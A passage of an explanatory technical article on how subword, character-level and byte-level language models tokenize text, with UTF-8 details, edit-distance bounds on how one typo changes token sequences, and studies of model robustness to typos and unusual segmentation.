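# Character-level and byte-level language models as a defence against small changes to text, and what their longer sequences cost

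## How language models read text: tokens, characters and bytes

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting what comes next. The network does arithmetic, so a program must first turn the text into a sequence of numbered units, called tokens. Almost every current model uses a subword tokenizer, which cuts text into frequent words and word fragments (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*). A byte-level model instead reads the bytes in which computers store the text, roughly one per letter in English. A character-level model reads the characters themselves.

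According to LMU Munich's news release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the model behind ChatGPT receives “LMU München” as three chunks, “LM”, “U” and “München”. The number that stands for “München” carries no information about its seven letters. In *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2026) argue that this loss of detail does most harm where single characters decide the meaning, as in computer code. It also matters for misspelled text. A reader still recognises the city in “Münhcen”, but a tokenizer is unlikely to have a single token for the misspelling, so it will split the word into fragments.

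Researchers have therefore proposed byte-level and character-level models as a defence against small changes to text, but these models have to process longer sequences. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) say that byte sequences are on average at least four times as long as subword sequences, and that all the leading language models still use subword tokens.

### Characters and their bytes

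Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number. Version 18.0, released in September 2026, contains 172,808 characters (Unicode Consortium, 2026). The Latin letter a has the number 97, written U+0061 in hexadecimal. The Cyrillic letter а looks the same in most typefaces but has a different number, U+0430.

To store these numbers, nearly all websites use an encoding called UTF-8. A byte consists of eight bits and can take 256 values, too few for all of Unicode, so UTF-8 spends between one and four bytes on a character. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, sets out the patterns:

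| Character numbers | Bytes | Bit pattern | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 1 | 0xxxxxxx | Unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 2 | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | Accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew, Arabic |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 3 | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | Most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 4 | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | Emoji, rarer Chinese characters |

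The bits of the character's number fill the places marked x. For the Cyrillic а, the number U+0430 is 10000110000 in binary. The first five bits go into the first byte and the other six into the second, which gives 11010000 10110000, or 208 and 176 in decimal. The Latin a is the single byte 97. Replacing the Latin a with the Cyrillic а makes no visible change on the screen, but it replaces one byte with two different ones. Some characters are invisible but still take up bytes, such as the zero-width no-break space (U+FEFF), which takes up three.

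UTF-8 encodes each character separately. The first byte of a character shows how many bytes the character uses, so a program can find character boundaries from any point in a file.

A character-level model has to handle a great many characters, most of which never occur in its training text. *Between words and characters*, a survey of tokenization (Mielke et al., 2021), describes how the character-level model CANINE handles this. It runs the character numbers through several hash functions, which map them into smaller sets, so that many characters share parameters. Byte-level models avoid the problem because 256 entries cover every text in every script, but some scripts need more bytes per character than others. The Japanese word for “the Japanese language” has three characters and nine bytes, while a three-letter English word has three bytes.

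Byte-level models are sometimes called "tokenizer-free". Minixhofer and colleagues prefer to say that UTF-8 is the tokenizer and the 256 bytes are its vocabulary, which is more accurate. A standards body fixed this vocabulary in advance, whereas a subword tokenizer learns its vocabulary from a sample of text.

### How a subword tokenizer learns its vocabulary

The most common tokenization method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data compression algorithm. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation. Translation models of the time had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could do little with words outside it.

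Training starts from a text in which each word is a row of single characters followed by an end-of-word marker. The algorithm counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. Each round adds one symbol, so the final vocabulary size is the number of distinct characters plus the number of merges. The number of merges is the only setting the designer has to choose.

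Sennrich and colleagues supply a short program with a toy dictionary: “low” occurs 5 times, “lower” 2 times, “newest” 6 times and “widest” 3 times. The letters “e” and “s” are adjacent nine times, and no pair is more frequent, so the first merge creates “es”. The second adds “t” to make “est”, and the third attaches the end-of-word marker. The fourth and fifth merges create “lo” and “low”. After nine merges, the whole words “newest” and “low” are single tokens.

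To split new text, the tokenizer breaks each word into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word “lowest” is not in the toy dictionary, but the tokenizer splits it sensibly into “low” and “est”. A typo that turns “newest” into “newset” removes the pair “es”, so the merges that built on it no longer apply. Instead of one token, the tokenizer produces “new”, “s”, “e”, “t” and the end marker.

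Real vocabularies hold roughly 30,000 to 300,000 entries, and their contents depend on the training text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, gives the example of “teh”. A tokenizer trained on web pages full of this typo may well have a single token for it, while one trained on carefully edited prose probably does not.

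Before any counting begins, most tokenizers cut the text at spaces, and often at punctuation too. This step is called pre-tokenization. Merges cannot cross these cuts, so “New York” can never become one token, however often it occurs. The rules vary between tokenizers, as Altıntaş and colleagues show. GPT-2's tokenizer always separates “we'll” into “we” and “'ll”, while the tokenizer for BLOOM, a multilingual model, can keep it whole. GPT-4's tokenizer breaks long numbers into groups of three digits, so 1337 becomes “133” and “7”. Many tokenizers treat “hello” with a space in front of it and “hello” without one as two distinct tokens. A stray space inside a word therefore changes where the text is cut before any merging starts.

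Two well-known alternatives to BPE are WordPiece and Unigram. WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's text-classification model BERT, splits a word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning, then repeats this on the remainder. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced Unigram, which starts from an oversized vocabulary, removes the least useful entries, and splits text into the tokens whose probabilities have the highest product.

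The same vocabulary usually allows a text to be cut in many ways, called segmentations. Kudo lists five for “Hello World”. One is “Hell”, “o” and “world”, numbered 13586, 137 and 255; another is “H”, “ello” and “world”, numbered 320, 7363 and 255. A person would read the same greeting in both cases, but a translation model gets two inputs that share only their last number, and it has to learn from its training data that they mean the same thing.

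The term "byte-level BPE" is confusing because models that use it are subword models. GPT-2 and various later models start their merges from bytes instead of characters, which lets the tokenizer encode any text, including symbols that never appeared in training. Frequent words still become single tokens, and the model receives those tokens rather than the bytes inside them. Models whose tokenizers have "byte fallback", meaning that the vocabulary includes the 256 bytes for encoding rare symbols, are also subword models. A true byte-level model, such as Google's ByT5, takes bytes as its input units even for common words.

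### From token numbers to predictions

Each token number selects a row of a large table called the embedding table. The row is a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers that training has adjusted. The token numbers themselves have no meaning, so tokens 255 and 256 may be unrelated. If a tokenizer splits “dogs” into “dog” and “s”, the model can reuse what it has learned about “dog”, but if “dogs” has its own entry, training has to adjust a separate vector for it. In a plain byte-level model, the table has little more than 256 rows, and the vector for the letter g has very little to do with dogs, so the rest of the network must combine letters into words.

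In most current models, the rest of the network is a Transformer. It keeps one vector for each position in the sequence and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with a step called attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes weights over the positions it may draw from and adds a weighted sum of their contents to the position's own vector. A feed-forward step then runs each vector separately through the same small network. After the last layer, a text-generating model uses the final vector to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next unit. In such a model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. BERT and related models, which people use to classify or label text, also let each position draw on later ones.

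Multiplying the successive predictions gives the probability of a whole sequence:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In a subword model the x's are tokens, so the model defines probabilities for strings of tokens and only indirectly for strings of characters. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* notes that, as a result, the processing of a prompt is very sensitive to whether it ends with a space.

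A language model can process all positions in a prompt at once, because the whole prompt is available from the start. It generates text one unit at a time, because each new unit is part of the input for the next prediction. Every generated unit therefore requires another pass through the layers, and a standard model spends the same fixed amount of computation on each. The word “doctor” takes one pass if it is a single token and six if the model writes it byte by byte. This makes an unmodified byte-level model slow, so several designs merge neighbouring bytes into larger internal units called patches.

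### Noise and attacks

A perturbation is a small change to a text, generally one that leaves a person able to read it. The common kinds look like this when applied to one word:

| Perturbation | “doctor” becomes | How it usually comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | docotr | Hasty typing |
| OCR error | d0ctor | Software for reading scanned pages takes the letter o for a zero |
| Changed case | DOCTOR | Headings, emphasis, a stuck caps-lock key |
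| Spacing error | doc tor | Typing, or line breaks in copied documents |
| Look-alike character | dоctor, with a Cyrillic о in second place | Mixed keyboards, or deliberate disguise |
| Invisible character | doctor, with a zero-width character after the c | Copied web text, or deliberate disguise |

Noise means perturbations that arise by accident, or that an experimenter draws at random, without regard to the model. Altıntaş and colleagues had native speakers put together realistic examples in five languages, including Turkish typed on an English keyboard, where “ş” becomes “s”.

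In an attack, someone chooses perturbations to make the model fail. For example, a spammer might keep replacing letters until a filter lets the message through. The Unicode Consortium cites research showing that attackers can also target AI applications with sequences of variation selectors, invisible characters that normally select the form of the symbol before them. Version 18.0 of the Unicode standard recommends that software make irregular uses of these characters visible.

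The same edit can be noise in one message and an attack in another, since a Cyrillic о may come from a bilingual typist or from a fraudster. Unlike random noise, a fraudster can try many edits and choose one that works. Suppose that a random one-letter edit makes a classifier fail with a probability of 2%. Under random noise, the classifier would lose about one correct answer in fifty, which few users would notice. If an attacker tries 100 different edits on the same message, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, assuming for simplicity that the outcomes are independent. A model can therefore do well in a noise test and still be easy to attack, so one kind of test cannot replace the other.

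Anyone considering replacing a subword tokenizer with bytes or characters needs to know how much robustness to noise and attacks the model would gain, and how much extra computation the longer sequences would require. The gain is less certain than the mechanism might suggest. Mielke and colleagues report the argument that character-level models cope better with noise, possibly because noise changes a subword sequence so drastically. They also report a review of character-level translation systems that found no advantage on text from unfamiliar domains, and another study that found much the same for noisy text written by ordinary internet users.

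## How far one edit changes the sequence a model reads

The claim that a typo changes a subword sequence far more than a sequence of letters is about inputs, so anyone can check it by hand. The usual way to count the changes is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single units (letters, bytes or tokens) that turns one sequence into another. *LLBPE* (2026), which describes a tokenizer for graphics processors, counts token edits this way to compare its tokenizer's output with that of a reference tokenizer.

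Programs find the distance by filling in a table. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i units of one sequence and the first j units of the other. The table starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and every other entry follows from its neighbours:

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

Here c is 0 if the units at i and j are the same and 1 if they differ. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution.

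Deleting the c from "doctor" is one edit, and swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "docotr", counts as two. If two sequences have no unit in common, the edit distance between them is the length of the longer one.

### Characters and bytes

One character edit is one edit to the input of a character-level model.

For a byte-level model, the count depends on how many bytes the edited character has. UTF-8 encodes every character separately, so an edit to one character leaves the bytes of all the others alone. Inserting or deleting a character inserts or deletes between one and four bytes. Replacing a character of p bytes with one of q bytes takes at most as many edits as the larger of p and q: overwrite as many bytes as the shorter character has, then add or remove the rest. For any two texts x and y, therefore,

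byte edits(x, y) ≤ 4 × character edits(x, y)

Inserting a four-byte emoji reaches this limit of four byte edits. Ordinary typos stay well below it. A wrong letter in an English word changes one byte. Someone who types Turkish on an English keyboard and writes s for ş replaces the bytes 197 and 159 with the single byte 115, which takes two byte edits. Mistyping the Cyrillic а as б takes only one, because the two letters share their first byte.

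The limit applies to each Unicode character, but a reader may see several characters as one symbol. The Japanese flag emoji, for example, consists of two characters that stand for J and P, and takes up eight bytes.

### Subword tokens

A small BPE tokenizer might have five merges, in this order: d+o, c+t, do+ct, o+r, doct+or. Each applies once to “doctor” and reduces the number of units by one, so the six letters become a single token.

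Deleting the c from “doctor” leaves “dotor”. The merge c+t no longer applies, so the tokenizer can't form “ct”, “doct” or “doctor”. Only d+o and o+r still apply, which leaves three tokens, “do”, “t” and “or”. Changing the single token “doctor” into these three takes one substitution and two insertions, so one byte edit has become three token edits.

The same tokenizer responds very differently to other edits of the same word:

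| Text | Character edits | Byte edits | Tokens | Token edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctors | 1 | 1 | doctor, s | 1 |
| doctr | 1 | 1 | doct, r | 2 |
| dotor | 1 | 1 | do, t, or | 3 |
| dоctor, with a Cyrillic о in second place | 1 | 2 | d, о, ct, or | 4 |
| docotr | 2 | 2 | do, c, o, t, r | 5 |

An added s leaves all five merges in place. The Cyrillic о looks harmless on the screen, but it blocks the very first merge and everything that builds on it. (The table assumes that merging starts from characters. If it starts from bytes, the Cyrillic letter splits in two, and the count rises to five.)

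Real vocabularies behave similarly, though often less dramatically. Altıntaş and colleagues list how several tokenizers split “doctro”. GPT-2's tokenizer, which has “doctor” as one token, splits the misspelling into “doct” and “ro”. That is two token edits, the same number as the byte edits in ByT5's input. But none of GPT-2's original token sequence remains, while the first four letters in ByT5's input are unchanged. Any comparison should therefore consider how much of the sequence stays the same as well as the number of edits.

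If the tokenizer first splits the text at spaces, an edit inside a word can change every token of that word but no token of any other word. A word has at most as many tokens as bytes, so the number of token edits is at most the word's length in bytes before or after the edit, whichever is longer. This holds for BPE, WordPiece and Unigram.

This limit is not very high for ordinary prose. In Altıntaş and colleagues' sample text, ByT5 needed on average 4.40 tokens per word in English, 6.49 in Turkish and 7.72 in Farsi. A typo in an average English word therefore cannot cause many more token edits than a byte-level model's worst case of four byte edits. But the byte-level limit stays at four even in a word of thirty letters, and in practice an English typo causes one byte edit.

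Numbers are a special case because deleting the first digit can change every token, however long the number is. GPT-4 splits digits into groups of three, so “123456789” becomes “123”, “456” and “789”. Without its first digit, the number becomes “234”, “567” and “89”.

### A misplaced space in Turkish

An edit that adds, removes or moves a space affects two words. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of “gün sayısı”, Turkish for “number of days”, which becomes “güns ayısı” when the space moves one place to the right. For a character-level model, this changes two characters, because the space and the s swap places. For a byte-level model, it changes two of the phrase's thirteen bytes, because the space and the s are one byte each.

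The multilingual version of BERT reads the correct phrase as two tokens, “gün” and “sayısı”. After the slip it reads four, “gün”, “s”, “ay” and “ısı”. The first token is unchanged, so the distance between the two sequences is three token edits. Llama 3.2's tokenizer also splits the correct phrase into “gün” and “sayısı”, but after the slip it produces “gü”, “ns”, “ay” and “ısı”. Neither original token remains, so the distance is four. Both tokenizers also produce “ay”, the Turkish word for moon or month, which is unrelated to the phrase.

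A large change in the tokens may sometimes help the model. "Saatteki" means "in the hour", and "saatdeki" is a common misspelling of it. The tokenizers of BLOOM and Gemma 2 split the correct form into "sa", "atte" and "ki", which hides the root "saat" (hour). They split the misspelling into "saat", "de" and "ki", which are the meaningful parts of the word and arguably more useful to the model.

### Text without word boundaries

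Splitting text at spaces greatly limits how far an edit's effects spread, but some text has few or no spaces. In *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, Berglund and van der Merwe (2023) point out that Thai, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, and that programmers often strip unnecessary spaces from code to make files smaller. In such text, a single piece may be very long.

WordPiece's longest-match rule always takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits next. Suppose the vocabulary consists of “a”, “b”, “ab” and “ba”. The text “abababab” becomes “ab” four times. If its first letter is deleted, the remaining “bababab” becomes “ba”, “ba”, “ba” and “b”. The two sequences have no token in common, so deleting one letter causes four token edits.

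If "ab" occurs n times in a row, the tokenizer produces n tokens, and deleting the first letter changes all n of them. Since n can be arbitrarily large, there is no fixed limit on how many tokens a single edit can change.

The tokens keep differing because the two versions never again have a cut in the same place. The tokenizer starts each token where the last one ended, and the deletion puts it one letter out of alignment. If both versions had a cut at the same point after the edit, the remaining text would be identical and would produce the same tokens. A space is such a point if the tokenizer always cuts there.

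The matching rule causes this, not the vocabulary. With the same four entries and the merges a+b and then b+a, BPE also splits “abababab” into four “ab” tokens. On “bababab” it first merges every a with the b that follows it, which gives “b”, “ab”, “ab” and “ab”, so only the first token changes.

Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, proves that for BPE with m merges, one edited symbol causes at most (m+1)(m+2)/2 token edits. The proof requires every merge that creates a token to come before all merges that use it, as is the case in GPT-2's list. With a single merge, a+b, the limit is three, and inserting a c in the middle of “ab” reaches it, because one token becomes “a”, “c” and “b”.

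For the toy tokenizer with five merges, the limit is 21 tokens. For GPT-2's 50,000 merges, it is about 1.25 billion, far more tokens than any prompt contains. A better proof could not lower the general limit much, because Nidhögg constructs lists of m merges for which one edit changes about m²/10 tokens. In practice, the limit is therefore the length of the word, or of the uninterrupted text where there are no spaces.

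The condition on the order is necessary. Berglund and van der Merwe give a list with the merges c+ab, ab+c and a+b, in that order, although the first two need the “ab” that the last one creates. A tokenizer using this list splits “abcabcabc” into three “abc” tokens. If a c is added in front, it produces three “cab” tokens and then “c”. As with longest match, the change runs to the end of the text, however long it is. Training from pair counts never produces such a list, because a pair that contains “ab” cannot be counted until “ab” exists.

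Cuts can also move without much effect on the tokens. With the single merge l+l, a row of eight l's becomes four tokens “ll”. Deleting the first letter leaves three tokens “ll” and one “l”. Every cut now falls between different letters, but the token sequence has changed by only one substitution, at the end. Nidhögg finds merges like this, which join two copies of the same token, in all four production vocabularies he examines. The first merge in the GPT-4 and Llama 3 vocabularies joins two spaces. The model receives the tokens rather than the positions of the cuts, so edit distance is the better guide to what it reads.

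Edits also reach much farther to the right than to the left. Nidhögg calculates that with GPT-2's merges, even if the text isn't first split at spaces, new text can change only tokens in the 129 bytes before it. There is no such limit on how far after the edit token boundaries can change.

One edit can also make WordPiece replace an entire word with a single “unknown” token. By the formal definition in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020), this happens if at any point no vocabulary entry fits, and any pieces already found are discarded. BERT's tokenizer also replaces any word of more than 100 characters this way, according to *Delta Tokenizer* (2026). That length limit keeps the effect of an edit within 100 tokens, but the replacement loses information. If “doctor” is a single token and someone replaces one of its letters with a symbol outside the vocabulary, the model receives no information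 about which word was there, even though the distance between the old and new token sequences is only one.

### From changed units to changed vectors

Edit distance treats any two different tokens as equally different, which is a reasonable approximation for a subword model. The misspelling “dotor” is split into “do”, “t” and “or”, whose embeddings need not resemble the embedding of “doctor”, either individually or combined. If “dotor” appeared often enough in the training data, the model's later layers may have learned to process the three tokens like “doctor”, but what they learned would be specific to this misspelling.

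In a plain byte-level model, the letters d, o, t, o and r in “dotor” select exactly the vectors that they select in “doctor”. One vector is missing and the other five are the same. The last three do move one place forward, and Transformers take account of position, but they all move together and keep their distances from one another. (Models that group bytes into patches lose part of this advantage, because an edit can move a patch boundary.)

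After a typo, a character-level or byte-level model still reads familiar symbols. This is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise the word. The later layers still have to combine the letters into a word, and a process that succeeds for “doctor” may fail for “dotor”. Whether the model recognises the misspelled word depends on its training.

### What the bound leaves open

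Suppose one character edit causes at most C edits in the sequence a network reads, and each of those edits changes the network's output by at most L, measured for example as a difference in probability. Then one character edit changes the output by at most C × L. Reading bytes keeps C at four or less but does not limit L, which depends on the trained weights. A subword model with a large C and a small L could therefore be less sensitive to a character edit than a byte-level model.

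Reading bytes does not limit how much one edit can change a model's output. For example, a spam filter that rejects every message with an odd number of bytes would reverse its verdict whenever a one-byte letter was deleted, although that deletion changes its input as little as possible. A trained network can also have inputs at which one byte changes the result, and an attacker will look for them. Other methods can prove a limit on how much a particular model's output changes.

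Even among subword models, the number of token edits does not fully determine how strongly a model responds. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that the number of edits matters a great deal, but that at the same token distance, removing an important word disturbed a model's internal representation of a sentence more than respelling one did.

Some small edits should have a large effect on a model's output. "The pharmacy is now open" and "The pharmacy is not open" differ by one character and one byte, and by one token if the tokenizer has both "now" and "not" in its vocabulary. A model that gave the same answer for both sentences when asked whether the pharmacy is open would be stable, but it would be wrong about one of them.

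Altıntaş and colleagues changed “The number of days in a week is” to “The number of days in a weak is”. Again one letter has changed, and both words are single tokens in the vocabularies. Here a person would ignore the change and answer seven, but it made six of their fourteen models fail. A good model has to ignore the a in “weak” but act on the t in “not”, and edit distance does not distinguish the two cases.

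## Whether the changed segmentation causes the errors

A typo changes both the letters of a word and the places where a subword model's tokenizer splits it. A byte-level model avoids the changed splits but still receives the wrong letters, so how much it can gain depends on how much of the subword model's error comes from the splits. Researchers have studied this by comparing kinds of noise that break up tokens to different degrees, and by changing the splits in correctly spelled text.

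### Noise that breaks more tokens

The most detailed case for blaming the cuts comes from Tao and colleagues. They compared character noise, which replaces each character by a random one with a given probability, with word dropout, which deletes each word with the same probability. They then counted token edits per token of clean text. At a rate of 10%, five tokenizers gave these results (SentencePiece is a widely used program that implements Unigram and BPE):

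| Tokenizer | Word dropout | Character noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

Character noise changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as dropping words. Part of this gap arises because a word has several characters, so a 10% rate replaces several times as many characters as it deletes words. The difference per edit was smaller, with 2.7 to 3.7 tokens changed by replacing one character and 1.0 to 1.7 by deleting one word.

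Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into a single vector. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar vectors, and the main benchmark, STS-B, measures how well the similarity between vectors agrees with human ratings of sentence pairs. All nine models kept 87 to 89% of their score on clean text with 10% word dropout, but only 51 to 63% with 10% character noise.

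Tao and colleagues mainly study how much the models differ from one another. They measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 2.2% under word dropout and 14.2% under character noise. Their explanation is that each vocabulary splits a misspelled word differently, so models with different tokenizers receive differently damaged input. In two groups of models that each share a tokenizer, the coefficient under character noise was only 5.6% and 8.6%. But the models in each group also share much of their network design, which could itself make them respond alike.

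Another experiment kept the share of corrupted characters fixed but corrupted them in blocks. A block of twelve characters damages two or three neighbouring words, while twelve scattered characters can damage twelve. As the blocks grew from one character to twelve, token edits per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the spread between the models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This fits the explanation, but longer blocks also leave more words correctly spelled, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of broken tokens from that of wrong letters. It also measures the difference between models rather than how much performance each one loses.

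The token counts don't predict which of the nine models has the largest drop in score. GTR-T5's tokenizer has the table's highest figure for character noise, yet the model's score fell the most slowly under that noise.

Eighteen text-generating models showed the same pattern in a milder form, with a spread of 2.0% under word dropout and 4.8% under character noise. Tao and colleagues measured how far noise shifted these models' next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. In a subset of the models, the average shift at 10% noise was 0.30 for characters and 0.17 for words. Character noise caused more than six times as many token edits but shifted the output less than twice as far. Training on noisy text reduced the shift for characters to 0.17.

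Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that at equal token distance, a word edit moves the model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit. This is probably because deleting a word removes all its letters, whereas the fragments of a misspelled word still contain most of them.

### A model without tokens to break

A more direct test uses a model without a subword tokenizer. Tao and colleagues gave the character-level model CANINE and three subword models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) the same contrastive training, which adjusts a model until the vectors of sentences that belong together lie closer to each other than to those of other sentences. At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its clean STS-B score, while the subword models kept 49 to 55%. When words were missing, all four kept 85 to 90%, so CANINE is not more robust to every kind of change.

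However, only the contrastive training was the same. Each model had already had its own pretraining, the much longer phase in which a model learns from general text. CANINE might have learned something during pretraining that helps it handle noise but is unrelated to its input units.

Another result from Tao and colleagues suggests this concern is real. They gave identical contrastive training to eight subword models with different pretraining. The spread between the models fell from 14.3% to 2.8% under word dropout, but only from 29.7% to 13.0% under character noise. The models' different tokenizers may explain some of the remaining spread, but lasting effects of their different pretraining may also contribute.

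CANINE's 70% is well above the 51 to 63% of the nine sentence-embedding models. Those models' training also varied a great deal, so pretraining would need an unusually large effect to explain the whole lead. Character-level input probably helped, but one character-level model isn't enough to tell by how much. A cleaner test would pretrain two models on the same text with the same objective, one with characters and one with subwords.

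The subword models lost 47% of their score on average, while CANINE, which has no subword tokens, lost 30%. Even if reading characters explains the whole difference, it would prevent only a little over a third of the subword models' loss.

### Correct spelling with unusual cuts

If the changed segmentation were the main cause of the errors, splitting correctly spelled text in unusual places should do about as much damage as typos. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?* by replacing the usual tokens with smaller ones from the same vocabulary, leaving the text unchanged. In one version they chose the splits at random, and in another they made every character a token.

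The test covered 20 benchmarks and three instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further on requests and suitable answers. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance when the text was split into tokens at random and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Still, this is a harsh test, because it can change the tokens of every word in a prompt, while a typo usually changes those of one word.

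Unusual segmentation sometimes improved accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B was tested on choosing the right description of a piece of code, splitting the text into single characters raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9%. In sums with ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits from the right instead of the left raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

This robustness depends on instruction tuning. Base models, which have only had pretraining, responded to prompts split into single characters with garbled text such as “I aam glade tio hear”. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning. Both versions could repeat a word given in unusual tokens more than 90% of the time. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was correct but given in unusual tokens, the base version scored 48.2% and the tuned version 55.8%, about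 as good as guessing.

Both versions could therefore identify the word but not distinguish unusual segmentation from misspelling. Zheng and colleagues think the base model continues the text in the same apparently faulty style, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, examined how models recover words from single characters. They gave models text split into characters, compared the vectors inside each network with its embedding table, and checked whether the tokens normally used for that text were among the five best matches. At the best layer of Gemma-2-9B, they found about 96% of these tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found just over half.

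Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the early layers reduced how many of the usual tokens reappeared and how many questions the models answered correctly. Removing the recovered words from the early vectors also lowered accuracy. The models therefore seem to rebuild words and then work with those, instead of reasoning about letters directly.

Splitting the text into single characters lowered the scores of Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the three models, by 31 to 36 percentage points on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 2 to 9 points for the two larger models. Yet at its best layer, more of the usual tokens reappeared than in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of them reappeared only in the later layers, perhaps too late to help with the answer. Models presumably rebuild tokens less well when some of the letters are wrong, since they have only the letters to work from.

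### Other languages and weaker models

English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages with six tasks. On average, random cuts reduced performance by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting the text into single characters reduced it by 41%, 16% and 21% respectively. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, which used different benchmarks, random cuts reduced Llama-3.1-8B's performance by only about 12%.

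Smaller tokens also make the sequence longer, which might itself reduce accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated a test with science questions, using only segmentations within 5% of the usual length. With slightly longer sequences, accuracy in English barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.9%, but it fell from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. Changing the segmentation therefore reduced accuracy in Arabic and Hungarian even when the sequence hardly grew. Languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces were generally more sensitive.

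Jain, Day and Can (2026) found in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* that OLMo-2-7B solved fewer programming problems with unusual segmentation than with typos. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they put typos only in the description of each task and not in the surrounding code. But the result was broadly the same on maths problems, where typos could fall anywhere in the question. OLMo-2-7B also did worst of the models in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

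Random cuts may overstate the effect of the changed segmentation that a typo causes. A tokenizer always cuts a given misspelling in the same way, so the fragments of a common typo may well appear in a model's training data. The random cuts probably don't, because training normally uses only the tokenizer's standard cuts.

### Cuts and letters tested in the same models

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, tested unusual segmentations and changed letters on the same models and the same problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. Every word they gave typos got a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion. When adding typos or shuffling letters, they left numbers and words of one or two letters unchanged.

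| Input | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Correct text, each word cut at a random point | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Correct text, each character a token | 91.4% | 88.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 30% of words | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| Typos in 30% of words | 48.2% | 62.5% |
| Letters shuffled in all words | 40.7% | 35.8% |
| Typos in all words | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| Invisible character after each character | 43.4% | 10.0% |

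Cutting correct words in odd places made little difference, while changing the letters made a large one. Zhuo and colleagues rate shuffling a word's letters as more destructive to tokens than typos, but the models coped better with shuffling, which keeps all the letters. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 90.4% of the problems with the letters in every word shuffled, but only 16.0% with typos in every word, so its main difficulty was evidently the missing and wrong letters.

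The invisible characters leave every letter in place and in order. They also force the tokenizer to cut the text into single characters, but that alone lowered the scores of the two models in the table by only 2.7 and 5.3 points. Most of the damage must come from the extra characters. In one test, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 67.1% when these characters were all the same to 2.2% when they came from a set of 256. A byte-level model would receive them too, as three or four extra bytes each.

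One experiment does point to the tokenizer. Zhuo and colleagues inserted the visible letter A after each character, and accuracy fell to 3.2%, much lower than when they inserted two A's. They found that the tokenizer had often merged a single A with the letter next to it. When they forced it to split the same text into single characters, the anomaly disappeared. Only the segmentation had changed, and splitting the text more finely made it easier to process, as one would expect if reading bytes helps.

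### Does fragmentation predict the errors?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that fragmentation is the main cause of errors. They used milder typos, changing letters at one place in 10% of the words. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced letters with neighbours on the keyboard, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. Fillers such as "um" also lengthen the prompt, but they left accuracy almost unchanged at 84.0%.

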